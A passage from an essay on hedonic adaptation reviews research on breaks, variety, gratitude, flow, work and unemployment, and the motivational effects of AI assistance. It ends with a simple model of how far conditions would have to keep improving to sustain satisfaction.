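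If people's response to a pleasure dulls as it continues, a break should help it recover. Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis found in 2008 that people rated a three-minute massage more highly, and would pay more to repeat it, when a 20-second break interrupted it. In *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) made the less intuitive claim that commercials improve television. They showed 87 students an episode of the sitcom *Taxi* and asked them to compare it with *Happy Days* on a scale from −5 to +5, where positive scores favored *Taxi*. Students who saw the episode with commercials preferred *Taxi* (0.92), while those who saw it without them preferred *Happy Days* (−0.90). A separate group of students who only read about the procedure predicted the opposite.

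Another experiment ruled out the explanation that *Taxi* had looked good only beside bad advertisements. All 140 students saw the same two commercials and the same film about ducks. Those who saw the commercials before and after the film enjoyed its second half less than its first. Those who saw them in the middle showed no significant drop in enjoyment. Commercials also improved a Bollywood dance scene that people tended to tire of, but not a livelier one. Among people over 35, interruptions seemed to make a short cartoon worse.

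These results look much weaker now. Several of the original differences were barely statistically significant. A public record of replications, FORRT's *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, lists a 2019 attempt to repeat the television finding. There was no significant difference among the first 380 participants, but after the researchers increased the sample to 1,125, there was a significant difference in the opposite direction. The massage result might still be replicated, but the claim about television is probably wrong.

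A longer break means giving something up for a while. In *Give It Up*, Quoidbach and Dunn (2013) had 55 students eat a piece of chocolate in the laboratory and again a week later. In between, 16 ate no chocolate, 18 received about two pounds and instructions to eat as much as they comfortably could, and 21 received no instructions. After the second tasting, students who had abstained rated their positive mood at an average of 3.07 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.56 for those given plenty and 2.64 for those given no instructions. They also savoured the chocolate more, which meant paying attention to the taste, looking forward to the next piece, planning to tell a friend and visibly enjoying it.

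The abstainers' mood rose by a statistically insignificant 0.15 points from the first piece to the second, while the moods of the other two groups fell. Abstaining seems to have prevented a decline, as a remedy for adaptation should. But nine more students did not return for the second session, and seven of them were abstainers, which was 30% of those who started in that group, compared with 5% of everyone else. The students who dropped out may have been the ones who found a week without chocolate miserable. The remaining abstainers could also have been pleased with themselves for lasting the week, which would raise their mood however the chocolate tasted.

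Quoidbach and Dunn measured mood just after the chocolate, so they did not count any pleasure the abstainers missed during the week. A person who likes chocolate every day may lose more by giving it up than she gains from one better piece. Some theories even predict that a break will feel bad. In opponent-process theory, which Luhmann and Intelisano describe, the end of a pleasure sets off a temporary opposite feeling, such as the sadness of a couple who part after a wonderful date.

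Some pleasures need longer breaks than others. When people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks, they did not tire of it. But people who had heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times in a row had hardly recovered their enjoyment three weeks later. The order of experiences may also matter, since Kim (2023) found that enjoyment fades less when each helping is smaller than the last than when the helpings grow.

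### Variety and repetition

Variety can slow the fading of enjoyment even when only the labels differ. Joseph Redden reported in 2008 that people tired of eating jelly beans more slowly when the researchers labelled them by flavour, such as cherry or orange, than when they called them all jelly beans. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to perceived variety, since people see more differences in an experience when they divide it into more parts. Ruth could do the same by noticing the roses this week and the plums next month, rather than just the garden as a whole.

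Etkin and Mogilner (2016) found that people were happier when they filled a day or longer with varied activities, but less happy when they did so within an hour, apparently because they felt they had got less done. Switching tasks every ten minutes is tiring and may leave too little time to enjoy any of them.

Variety in quality can also backfire. Luhmann and Intelisano describe range-frequency theory, in which people judge an experience partly by where it falls between the worst and best they have known. If $S$ is the quality of tonight's dinner, its position in that range is

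$$\frac{S - S_{min}}{S_{max} - S_{min}}$$

Suppose Ruth's dinners have varied between 2 and 8, and tonight's is a 6. Its position in that range is $4/6$, or about 0.67. If a friend then takes her out for a 10, the next 6 will have a position of only $4/8$, or 0.5. A different dinner that was also a 6 would have given her variety without lowering the position of later ones. According to the theory, an experience also seems better when more of the earlier ones were worse, so a rare treat improves ordinary evenings less than a run of good dinners improves the best one.

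Most of this research assumes that repetition is dull. In *Bored?*, an overview for the International Society for the Science of Existential Psychology, the psychologist Ed O'Brien objects that the usual remedies amount to taking a break from a thing and enjoying something else until one feels refreshed. His 2019 paper *Enjoy It Again* had tested the assumption about repetition in seven experiments with 3,356 people. Everyone visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game once. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy repeating the experience, and others actually repeated it. The second time was often less enjoyable than the first, but more enjoyable than people had predicted.

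O'Brien found that people underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an experience, especially a complex one, mostly because they notice new details the second time. After watching a film once, they didn't realize how much they had missed. This agrees with Wilson and Gilbert's theory, since a film with more left to understand should hold people's interest longer. It also suggests choosing things in which people can keep noticing new details, such as a garden rather than, perhaps, a marble worktop. However, the experiments tested only one or a few repeats, and even a complex film must eventually run out of new details.

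### Gratitude and savouring

While breaks and variety change what happens to a person, gratitude and savouring change how much attention the person pays to what is already there. In principle this is cheaper, because Ruth can appreciate her dry walls without the builder coming back. Quoidbach and Dunn describe an experiment that changed only attention, in which Jaime Kurtz asked students at the University of Virginia to write about their approaching graduation and led some to feel that they had little time left and others that they had plenty. Over the next two weeks, those who felt short of time took more part in college life and became happier than the others, although all of them graduated on schedule.

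Researchers have tested gratitude more thoroughly. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn searched for preregistered experiments on how to become happier and found 48 papers. According to Scientific American, they found support for gratitude, being sociable and spending money on others, but no clear evidence for volunteering, meditation or random acts of kindness. In one experiment with more than 900 undergraduates, those who expressed gratitude in letters, texts or social media posts were happier and more satisfied with their lives the next day than those who listed their daily activities, though nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

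*Efficacy of seven gratitude interventions for promoting subjective well-being* (2025) reports a larger preregistered comparison of exercises such as grateful letters, texts and lists, some addressed to God. Compared with four control conditions, the exercises generally improved people's feelings but raised life satisfaction less consistently. The exercises that made people more grateful also improved their feelings more, which makes it more likely that gratitude itself was responsible.

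Dunn warns that the effects in preregistered studies are small. She compares the strategies to a diet on which people might lose about four pounds. Folk and Dunn were already sceptical in an earlier review of popular advice, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Nautilus, almost 95% of the experiments on mindfulness, exercise and contact with nature had too few participants to give reliable results. By that standard the chocolate experiment, with about 20 people in each group, was also too small.

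Some researchers think Folk and Dunn's standards are too strict. The neuroscientist Geoffrey Bird told the Science Media Centre that preregistration "doesn't magically make a bad study good", and that researchers can combine small studies to estimate an effect. That works if all the small studies are available. If researchers mostly published the ones that found a benefit, the combined estimate would be precise but exaggerated. The psychologist Simon Goldberg's objection about meditation is stronger, because Folk and Dunn left out hundreds of studies, including those of people with diagnosed mental health problems.

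Even the sound experiments on gratitude show only that people feel a little better after a grateful exercise than after a neutral one, not that gratitude slows adaptation. To test that, researchers would have to give people a lasting improvement, such as a new home, ask half of them to keep noticing and appreciating it, and compare the two groups a year or two later. Gratitude exercises might also become stale. Someone who writes every Sunday that she is thankful for her garden may be copying out the same sentence without thinking about it by the thirtieth week.

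### Noise, commuting and time with others

People often fail to get used to noise. The noise studies that Frederick and Loewenstein reviewed showed little sign of adaptation. In one of them, Neil Weinstein interviewed people living near a new highway four months after it opened and again a year later. They were about as annoyed as before, and more pessimistic about ever getting used to it.

This seems to conflict with laboratory evidence. Maclean's' *Commercials make TV more enjoyable* describes an experiment in which people listened to a vacuum cleaner and found the noise worse after a break, which suggests that they had been getting used to it. Both findings make sense if people adapt more easily to steady noise, since a vacuum cleaner makes a constant sound while traffic noise rises, falls and stops. Variety may keep people from adapting to bad things just as it does with good ones. If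 so, someone who can't remove a noise might do better to make it steadier. But a highway also disturbs sleep and conversation, which could keep people annoyed even if they stopped noticing the sound.

People are also said to adapt slowly to commuting, but the evidence is less consistent. Alois Stutzer and Bruno Frey found that Germans with longer commutes had lower life satisfaction, even though better pay or a nicer home should have made up for the journey. Later research using British panel data found no clear effect on average satisfaction, though one study associated longer commutes with worse mental health among women. These analyses don't test adaptation directly either, because they mostly compare long commutes with short ones instead of following people for years after their commute changed. Unpredictable traffic jams are a reason to expect slow adaptation, but many people commute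 by train and can read on the way.

Time with others is the most promising source of lasting satisfaction. Panel studies suggest that having a partner brings a lasting gain, and experiments suggest that everyday company helps too. Regan and Lyubomirsky (2024) argue that being sociable may be an especially effective way to raise well-being. In one preregistered experiment, researchers asked 71 adults to be bold, talkative and outgoing and another 76 to be calm, modest and quiet for a week. The outgoing group reported better moods, although introverts benefited less.

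Company might resist adaptation because other people keep changing and saying unexpected things. But Bhargave, Montgomery and Redden (2017) found in *Collective Satiation* that enjoyment of a repeated experience declines faster when people share it. Friends who watch the same clip ten times may add to each other's boredom, though conversations rarely repeat so exactly. The experiment on outgoing behaviour lasted only a week, so it can't show whether people who kept it up would still be in better moods a year later. The best evidence on lasting effects still comes from the German couples, who chose each other rather than being paired at random.

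## Do people need challenge and change to stay satisfied?

Breaks, variety and gratitude help people keep enjoying what they already have. But many people suspect that someone with nothing difficult to do and nothing new to look forward to will still become restless, even in the best home. Whether they are right depends partly on what "need" means.

Suppose Ruth has enough money never to work again and a gardener who does all the digging. Saying that she needs challenge could mean that anyone in her position would suffer without it, as anyone would without vitamin C. It could mean that most people in her position would be happier with something difficult to do, though a few would be fine without it. Or it could mean only that challenge is one source of satisfaction among several, and that Ruth could enjoy friends and music instead. One person who was content without challenge would disprove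 the claim that everyone suffers without it. A trial in which challenge made people happier on average would support the claim about most people, but it would not show whether friends and music could have done as well.

Challenge and change are also separate. A man who has played chess every evening for forty years has plenty of challenge but little change, while a woman who watches a new film every evening has change without much challenge.

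### Flow and the right level of difficulty

In the 1970s the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi interviewed rock climbers, chess players, dancers and surgeons about why they enjoyed such demanding activities. They described much the same state, which he called flow. *A Scoping Review of Flow Research* defines it as a gratifying absorption in a challenging activity that a person feels able to cope with. A climber in flow thinks only about the next hold, loses track of time and would do the climb again for no reward. In Csikszentmihalyi's model, flow occurs when the difficulty of an activity matches the person's skill. The climber becomes anxious if the climb is far too hard and bored if it is far too easy.

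A match between challenge and skill can't be enough for flow, because washing up is easy and takes little skill, and hardly anyone finds it absorbing. Later versions of the flow model therefore require both challenge and skill to be high, usually compared with the person's own average. Suppose Ruth rates the challenge of her current activity and her skill at it several times a day, from 0 to 10, and averages 4 for challenge and 5 for skill. Washing up, which she rates 1 on both, would not count as a flow activity, but pruning an old plum tree, which she rates 7 on both, would.

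In 1989 Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre applied this rule to 78 workers who carried pagers for a week and described their experience whenever the pager went off. The workers met the condition for flow about three times as often at work as in their free time, and they generally felt better when they met it. Yet they were more likely to wish they were doing something else when they were at work. They may have misjudged what they enjoyed. They may also have cared about whether they had chosen the activity, which is not part of the rule.

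The pager study can't show that challenge caused the good feelings, because people who are already in a good mood may take on harder things and feel more capable. The theory is also partly circular. Researchers count the balance of challenge and skill among the nine features of flow, so a questionnaire that covers all nine will link balance with flow partly by definition.

Direct tests have produced weaker results. In *Measuring Optimal Reading Experiences*, readers reported the most flow when a text was neither too easy nor too hard for them, but this pattern was only just statistically significant, and absorption in the text, which is central to flow, did not follow it. A preregistered study from 2023, *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, is a better test because the researchers controlled the difficulty. They had 311 people play a tactical game against a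 computer opponent that, without the players noticing, adjusted its play to be harder or easier relative to their skill. The difficulty had no significant effect on their enjoyment or engagement. One study of a short game can't refute flow theory, but the result makes it unlikely that enjoyment generally depends on getting the difficulty exactly right.

### Competence and autonomy

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan come closest to claiming that everyone suffers without certain things. In their self-determination theory, all people need to feel capable (competence), to feel that their actions are their own (autonomy) and to feel close to others (relatedness).

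Deci's best-known early experiment was about autonomy. In 1971 he had students solve puzzles and paid some of them for each solution. Once the payments stopped, those students spent less of their free time on the puzzles than they had before, apparently because the money had made the puzzles feel like a job. Better evidence that the needs are universal comes from a 2015 survey in which Beiwen Chen and colleagues questioned about a thousand students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, students who felt more capable, free and close to others had higher well-being even if they did not especially want those things, as one would expect if these are needs rather than preferences. But cheerful students probably also feel more capable and free than gloomy ones, so part of the link may come from well-being making students feel that their needs are met.

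In Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory, competence is the feeling of doing something effectively, even if it isn't hard. A gardener may feel capable when her tomatoes ripen, although tomatoes are easy to grow. If the theory holds for everyone, people need to do things well and by choice, but it doesn't follow that they need to struggle.

A German trial offers better evidence about autonomy because it randomly chose who would receive €1,200 a month for three years without conditions. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity policy brief by Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, reports that recipients' mental health, sense of purpose and life satisfaction improved a good deal, and that a substantial part of the gain remained after the payments ended. Recipients did not leave their jobs. They saved more, slept more, saw more of their friends and felt more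 in control of their lives.

The German result contrasts with the American trial of $1,000 a month, where the early relief had gone by the second year. Kasy and Lehner suggest that payments have to be generous and predictable before people can make major changes with them. This can explain only part of the difference, because the American payments were also large and lasted three years. The American recipients were also poorer. The German researchers linked the gains to autonomy because the two rose together, which is weaker evidence than the random assignment of payments gives that the money raised satisfaction. Whether or not autonomy was the cause, the German recipients became more satisfied without anyone giving them something difficult to do.

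### Why people avoid effort and also value it

Given two ways to the same reward, rats and people usually learn to take the easier one. People will even accept a smaller reward to avoid a demanding mental task. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) accept this in *The Effort Paradox* but collect much evidence that effort also makes things more valuable. People will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same furniture ready-made. They like a group more if they worked hard to get into it. They also save more of the money they earn than of the money they receive by luck, so the findings of lottery studies may not apply to income in general.

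People may value things more when they have worked for them because they want to believe the effort was worthwhile. That can't be the whole explanation, since rats, pigeons, starlings and locusts also value food more when it follows hard work, and locusts presumably don't need to justify their effort to themselves. Researchers who study animals favour an explanation based on contrast, in which effort is unpleasant and so makes whatever follows seem better.

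Effort makes what follows more enjoyable by contrast, but it doesn't necessarily make life happier overall. Suppose Ruth's mood is −2 while she digs and 3 when she sits down with a cup of tea afterwards. If she had spent the afternoon in an armchair with her mood at 1, the tea might have raised it only to 2. Digging therefore makes her feel one point better during the tea but three points worse during the afternoon, so she gains overall only if the better feeling lasts more than three times as long as the digging.

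Some people enjoy effort itself. Mountaineers value a climb partly because it is arduous, and people vary in how much they like thinking hard, a fairly stable trait. This enjoyment also seems to be partly learned. In studies that Inzlicht and colleagues describe, students and children rewarded for demanding tasks later persisted longer at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones, because they had learned to associate effort with reward. If people learn to enjoy effort this way, those who grow up without having to strive may miss it less than their parents would, which counts against a universal need for difficulty.

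### What a job provides besides pay

When the only factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed during the Great Depression, most residents lost their jobs. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied them, and their 1933 book describes people who had more free time than ever but became listless, lost track of their days and borrowed fewer books from the library. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides income. It structures their time, keeps them active, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose and gives them a recognised place in society. Losing these would help explain why unemployed people do not seem to get used to being out of work.

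Ninety years later, the public employment service offered a job to everyone in the same municipality who had been unemployed for at least nine months. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluated the scheme. The 62 initial participants had spent about four and a half of the previous ten years unemployed. The researchers matched them in pairs and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. The organisers fitted the jobs, which included gardening, carpentry, childcare and renovating furniture, to each person's health and interests, and no one turned down an offer.

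In February 2021 only the early starters had begun work. The table compares their answers with those of people still waiting, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

| Outcome | Still waiting | Gain among early starters | Probability of so large a gain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective well-being | 0.58 | +0.15 | 3% |
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | +0.20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | +0.14 | 3% |
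| Activity | 0.56 | +0.11 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.57 | +0.09 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.55 | +0.06 | 16% |
| Structure to the day | 0.67 | +0.05 | 17% |

The gain in well-being is large. Kasy and Lehner estimate that the effect of holding a job was about double these figures, because early starters had been employed for only about half the days by then. The estimates are rough, though, because they come from 43 completed interviews. In their later policy brief, the two economists call the improvements in all five of Jahoda's benefits large, but those in social contact, purpose and structure could be due to chance.

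The benefits did not fade over the following year. In February 2022 the participants scored 0.13 higher than unemployed people in similar towns on the combined index of what work provides. The early starters' advantage a year before was 0.12. The 2022 comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized one because fewer than a third of the unemployed people in those towns replied.

Income also rose from €888 to €1,280 a month, or 44%, which makes the results harder to interpret. Relief of financial strain makes up nearly a third of the gain in the combined index. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effect of work from that of pay in an experiment in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, published in 2022. They gave some refugees a simple paid job collecting information about their neighbourhood and gave others the same amount of cash without work. The job improved psychological well-being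 far more than the cash did, and about two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a week without pay.

These experiments give good reason to think that many people who have lost their work, and most other sources of status and company, are better off with a job. However, the refugees had few alternatives, and the residents of Marienthal wanted jobs. Neither experiment tested the effect of difficulty, since collecting information is not hard and the Austrian organisers took care that nobody's job was too much for them. The benefit seems to have come from being active and useful among other people.

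### After an AI does part of the work

Experiments with AI tools show on a small scale how people feel when a task they would normally do themselves no longer takes effort. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and, on another day, a second one with ChatGPT 3.5. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with the AI. Some students could only approve or reject what it produced, others came up with the idea and outline and left the drafting to it, and the rest worked with it throughout.

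The students who only approved were less satisfied than the others, and in essays afterwards they expressed less pride in their stories. One felt "super removed" from the content. These students rated the flexibility of the process 5.10 out of 7 when they wrote alone and 4.31 when they only approved. The difference between the groups' changes in flexibility could be chance, but the pattern is informative because all the groups took about the same time. The approvers lacked control over the story. ChatGPT 3.5 was an old model by 2026, and a stronger one would presumably write a better story, but Hosanagar and Ahn expect the dissatisfaction to remain because they think it comes from people's wish to exercise judgement.

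Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, report similar results from three experiments with 651 people. Creative work with AI help was associated with less pleasure, less motivation to do it for its own sake, and a weaker feeling that the result authentically expressed its maker. In the first experiment people recalled past work, so they may have remembered AI projects that were unimportant to them anyway. Control over decisions may not be enough to prevent this loss. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people who analysed information with an AI felt about as much in charge of decisions as people who read it unaided, but felt less ownership of the result.

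The loss can carry over into the next task. Carson and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Wu and colleagues in which people who had used AI went on to lose more intrinsic motivation and become more bored than people who had relied on their own effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for the first 12 of 15 fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These people solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked unaided throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

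That first experiment was probably biased. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, which removed weak solvers from the unaided group but not those who had copied the AI's answers. In a second experiment, they tested everyone's skill beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the unaided group 77%, and the gap in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer significant. People who said they had asked the AI for direct answers skipped more (13%) than people who had asked for hints (5%), but they had chosen how to use the AI, so that choice may not have caused the difference.

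Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get quick answers come to expect them. This would be hedonic adaptation to ease, in which a problem that takes five minutes feels worse to someone whose last twelve took ten seconds each. The effect would then also be temporary, but nobody has tested whether people recover after a day of working unaided.

Not every study finds a loss. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* cites trials in which language students became more motivated when AI tools made them feel more in control and less anxious. The programmers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) agreed that AI was most helpful with monotonous tasks (4.5 out of 5 on average), but were divided on whether it made their work more fulfilling (2.9). People seem happier to hand over chores than the part of a task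 they regard as theirs. The experiments lasted minutes or weeks and measured how people felt about a task, so they are weak evidence about satisfaction with life as a whole.

### Fifteen minutes with nothing to do

The most famous evidence that people can't bear an uneventful life comes from a 2014 study by Timothy Wilson, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, who left students alone in a room for 15 minutes with only their thoughts. Before going in, 55 students tried a mild electric shock, and 42 of them said they would pay to avoid another. While alone, they could press a button to shock themselves, and 18 of the 42 did so at least once.

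Wilson and Gilbert concluded that many people found their own thoughts so unpleasant that they preferred pain. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. Most of the 42 participants never pressed the shock button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice. Of the 18 who did press it, 14 mentioned curiosity as a reason and four mentioned boredom. In the earlier studies, people had rated time alone with their thoughts near the middle of the scale, which the questionnaire labelled "somewhat enjoyable". In Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), *Would you fund this movie?*, the original team replied that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised by how little they did. They compared this to an investor deciding whether to back a film that a test audience found only middling. That is a fair point about enjoyment,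 but middling ratings don't show that people preferred pain to their own thoughts.

Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, ran four experiments with 254 people to test explanations for why people give themselves electric shocks when asked to think for pleasure. In the first, people had buttons for a mild, a familiar, a strong and a random shock. Of the 70 people, 62 shocked themselves, and most tried every strength, though the mild shock would have been enough if they only wanted a distraction from thinking. In a later experiment, helping people to think pleasant thoughts did not stop them from shocking themselves. Curiosity fits these results better than a wish to escape. Boredom also played some part, since people who were more bored pressed the buttons more often.

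When nothing happens, many people will make something happen, even something slightly painful, but they aren't necessarily suffering. In the first of Eder's experiments, people's mood was almost the same after the 15 minutes as before.

Boredom may signal that a situation offers little reward or little to learn, according to one of the theories that Inzlicht and colleagues review. This would fit the models in which good feelings depend on prediction errors. On this theory, boredom is a reason to want change, but a harder task relieves it only when it brings something new. Copying a telephone directory backwards is harder than copying it forwards but no more interesting. An easy activity with frequent surprises, such as watching birds at a feeder, could work better.

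### Interesting lives and satisfied ones

The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi thinks change matters in its own right. He and Erin Westgate describe a psychologically rich life as one full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. They distinguish it from a happy life, which is comfortable and pleasant, and a meaningful life, which serves a purpose. A year in a foreign city where one is lonely, confused and constantly learning might be rich without being happy.

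Oishi and his colleagues asked people in nine countries whether they would choose a happy, a meaningful or a psychologically rich life if they could have only one. Most chose the happy life. Between about 7% and 17%, depending on the country, chose the rich one. But when the researchers asked Americans and Koreans to imagine undoing their biggest regret, roughly three in ten said their lives would have been richer. In another study, students who spent a term abroad afterward reported a richer life than students who had stayed at home, but not a happier or more meaningful one.

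If Oishi is right, a minority of people value variety even at the expense of satisfaction, so it is unlikely to be something everyone needs to be satisfied. However, choices between brief descriptions of imaginary lives are not very reliable evidence. Someone who picks "happy" may assume that a happy life would also be interesting.

### People who do well without much of either

On average, retirement does little harm to life satisfaction, which suggests that people don't need demanding work to stay satisfied. In a 2012 study of German panel data, Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein found that people who retired voluntarily were about as satisfied with their lives as before. They were less satisfied with their income and more satisfied with their free time, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. People who had to retire against their will, for example because they lost their job, became less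 satisfied with their lives. Self-determination theory would predict that difference, since both groups stopped working but only one chose to.

Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although their days had no more structure, company or activity than before. This is harder to reconcile with Jahoda's account, because only their status had changed, from unemployed to retired. Much of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from failing to do what others expect of a person of working age, and that harm might shrink in a society where few people worked.

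Retired people are an imperfect guide to a society without work. Most have savings or a pension, friends who retire at about the same time, and decades of work to look back on. A 25-year-old who had never had a job would lack those memories, which can be a lasting source of pleasure.

The Swedish lottery winners who cut back on work also stayed more satisfied with their lives, but they worked only slightly less, so this is weak evidence about idleness. Many people are content with little change, which is stronger evidence. In 2005, Robert Biswas-Diener and colleagues reported on their survey of Amish people in Illinois, Maasai in Kenya and Inughuit in northern Greenland, and all three groups were on average satisfied with their lives. Amish communities deliberately limit novelty, but they also expect hard physical work and provide a great deal of company, so their contentment is stronger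 evidence against a universal need for change than against a need for challenge.

The evidence better fits the idea that most people want to be active, competent and useful to others than the claim that everyone suffers without challenge or without change. Work, family, a garden or a religion may each satisfy much of that desire. Individuals differ, though, and averages can hide people who do suffer without challenge, such as a retired surgeon who is unhappy with so much free time.

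### Games and real stakes

If some people do need difficulty, it matters whether invented difficulty is enough. Nobody has to play chess or run a marathon, and the result matters little to anyone but the participants. Yet these activities can absorb people completely, and most of Csikszentmihalyi's first examples were of this kind.

Higher stakes may even spoil the enjoyment of a challenge that matches a person's skill. *Predictors of flow state in performing musicians* reports that the match between challenge and skill seems to predict enjoyment better in sport and games than in activities where failure has consequences. It describes a study in which students reported high flow on unimportant tasks when the difficulty matched their skill. On important tasks, they reported more flow when their skill exceeded the difficulty.

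People seem to want a reason for their effort, though a weak one is often enough. Neuroscience News reports that busy people are happier than idle ones, even when they have to be active. In a 2010 experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues, students could hand in a questionnaire nearby and wait, or walk for 15 minutes to hand it in elsewhere, and received a piece of candy either way. Most waited when the candy was the same at both places, but most walked when it was different. The walkers felt better afterwards, and so did students whom the researchers had told to walk.

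Visibly pointless work can discourage people. In 2008 Dan Ariely and colleagues paid students a declining amount for each Lego figure they built. Some students' finished figures accumulated on the desk, while for others the experimenter took each figure apart as they built the next. The first group built about eleven figures on average and the second about seven. But chess players don't mind putting the pieces away after a game, so effort apparently doesn't need a lasting product as long as it has a goal that the person accepts, such as the one set by the rules of a game.

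Games differ in what they provide besides challenge. A football club gives its members company, a weekly timetable, a shared aim and a recognised position, which is nearly everything on Jahoda's list. A person who solves puzzles alone gets little of this. Even a football club may not give its members the knowledge that someone would be worse off without their effort, as the children and elderly residents of Marienthal might have been. Some activities combine a game's challenge with helping others. Inzlicht and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave more to a charity when the fundraiser was a five-mile run than when it was a picnic. The run served a real cause, though people could have sent the money from home.

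## Could steadily improving conditions keep people satisfied?

Even people with plenty to do might want their lives to keep improving. If they get used to whatever they have, a planner could try to keep them happy by making every year a little better than the last. In *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, Brickman and Campbell (1971) were pessimistic about what adaptation would mean for anyone trying to design a happier society.

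Brickman and Campbell assumed that people respond to money and prestige by the same laws that govern how they judge weights. A clerk would then judge her salary against what she used to earn, what her colleagues earn and how the rest of her life is going, and a raise would please her only until she got used to it. In a passage that Luhmann and Intelisano quote, they called pleasure "an ever-receding illusion" for anyone who pursues it as a goal. Stasiuk's *Hedonic Treadmill* quotes another line from Brickman's work, that people have to "seek new levels of stimulation merely to maintain old levels of subjective pleasure". On this view, improving conditions would keep people satisfied only while the improvements continued.

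Brickman and Campbell's way off the treadmill was "abandoning all evaluative judgments", but they gave little detail about what this would involve. Taken literally, it would mean that Ruth no longer considered a dry flat better than a damp one. She might then not mind the neighbour's kitchen, but she would also have no reason to leave the damp flat. If feelings exist partly to help people choose, as Rayo and Becker think, this is a serious loss. A milder version, in which people stop comparing but keep their preferences, is more attractive, though the gratitude experiments suggest that changing how people look at their lives has small effects.

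The essay was theoretical and contained no new data on happiness. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, also object to its starting point. Eyes adjust to a dark room automatically, but someone who gets used to a small pension may have found cheaper hobbies, changed her mind about what matters, or come to rely on a neighbour who drives her to the shops. Klausen and colleagues see these as different processes that produce similar ratings. If they are right, the laws of sensation give no reason to expect people to adapt to every improvement equally fast, or completely.

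### How far conditions would have to rise

A simple model shows why completeness matters so much. Let $c$ be the quality of someone's conditions, $a$ the standard she is used to, and $h$ her happiness:

$$h = c - \lambda a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{da}{dt} = k\,(c-a)$$

Here $\lambda$ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much the standard counts against her, and $k$ is the speed at which the standard moves towards her conditions. In Frederick and Loewenstein's formula for Ruth's flat, $a$ was the speed, but here $a$ is the standard. When $\lambda$ is 1, this formula is theirs without the constant $C$.

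Suppose her conditions improve once, by $J$, and stay improved. At first her happiness rises by the whole of $J$, because her standard has not yet moved. After $t$ years the remaining gain is

$$J\left[1-\lambda\left(1-e^{-kt}\right)\right]$$

which eventually settles at $J(1-\lambda)$. Ruth's move from a 3 to a 7 was an improvement of 4. Suppose her standard closes half the gap every year. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, her gain falls from 4 to 2.8 after one year and 2.2 after two, and settles at 1.6. If $\lambda$ is 1, it falls to 2, then 1, and eventually to nothing.

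Suppose a planner wants to keep Ruth one point happier than she was. With $\lambda$ at 1, her gain is the gap between her conditions and her standard. When that gap is one point, her standard rises by $k$ points a year, so to keep it there the planner has to raise her conditions by $k$ points a year indefinitely. A half-life of one year makes $k$ about 0.69, so after the first point her conditions must rise by about 35 more over 50 years, almost nine times the improvement from her original move. If the improvements then stopped, the gain would halve every year, and she would end up about as happy as she was in the damp flat.

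With $\lambda$ at 0.6, a single improvement of 2.5 is enough, because 40% of it lasts. The planner could also raise her conditions by one point at first and add the remaining 1.5 gradually, most of it within ten years. The table gives the result for other values of $\lambda$, again with a half-life of one year.

| $\lambda$ | Single improvement that leaves a lasting gain of 1 | Total rise over 50 years that keeps the gain at exactly 1 |
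|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 30 |
| 1 | No improvement is large enough | 36 |

Conditions must improve forever to keep people satisfied only if adaptation is complete. Over one lifetime, though, a $\lambda$ of 0.99 requires nearly as much improvement as a $\lambda$ of 1, so a planner would want to know whether adaptation falls well short of complete.

The speed of adaptation also matters when adaptation is complete. If the half-life were five years instead of one, conditions would have to rise by only 0.14 points a year, or about 7 points in 50 years. Slowing adaptation would therefore help people who adapt completely as much as speeding up the improvements. Spreading the improvements out would make satisfaction more even from year to year but wouldn't add to the total. In the model, each point of improvement brings the same total pleasure whenever it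 arrives, as long as people live long enough to enjoy it.

### When people expect the next improvement

The model assumes that people's standards follow their conditions, but people also get used to changes in advance. Frederick and Loewenstein call this feedforward, and cite evidence that prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the most frustrating because they are already comparing the cell with freedom. Revolutions, too, tend to break out just after conditions begin to improve, perhaps because people come to expect more improvement than arrives. Citizens whose lives had got better every year for decades would surely expect the next improvement too.

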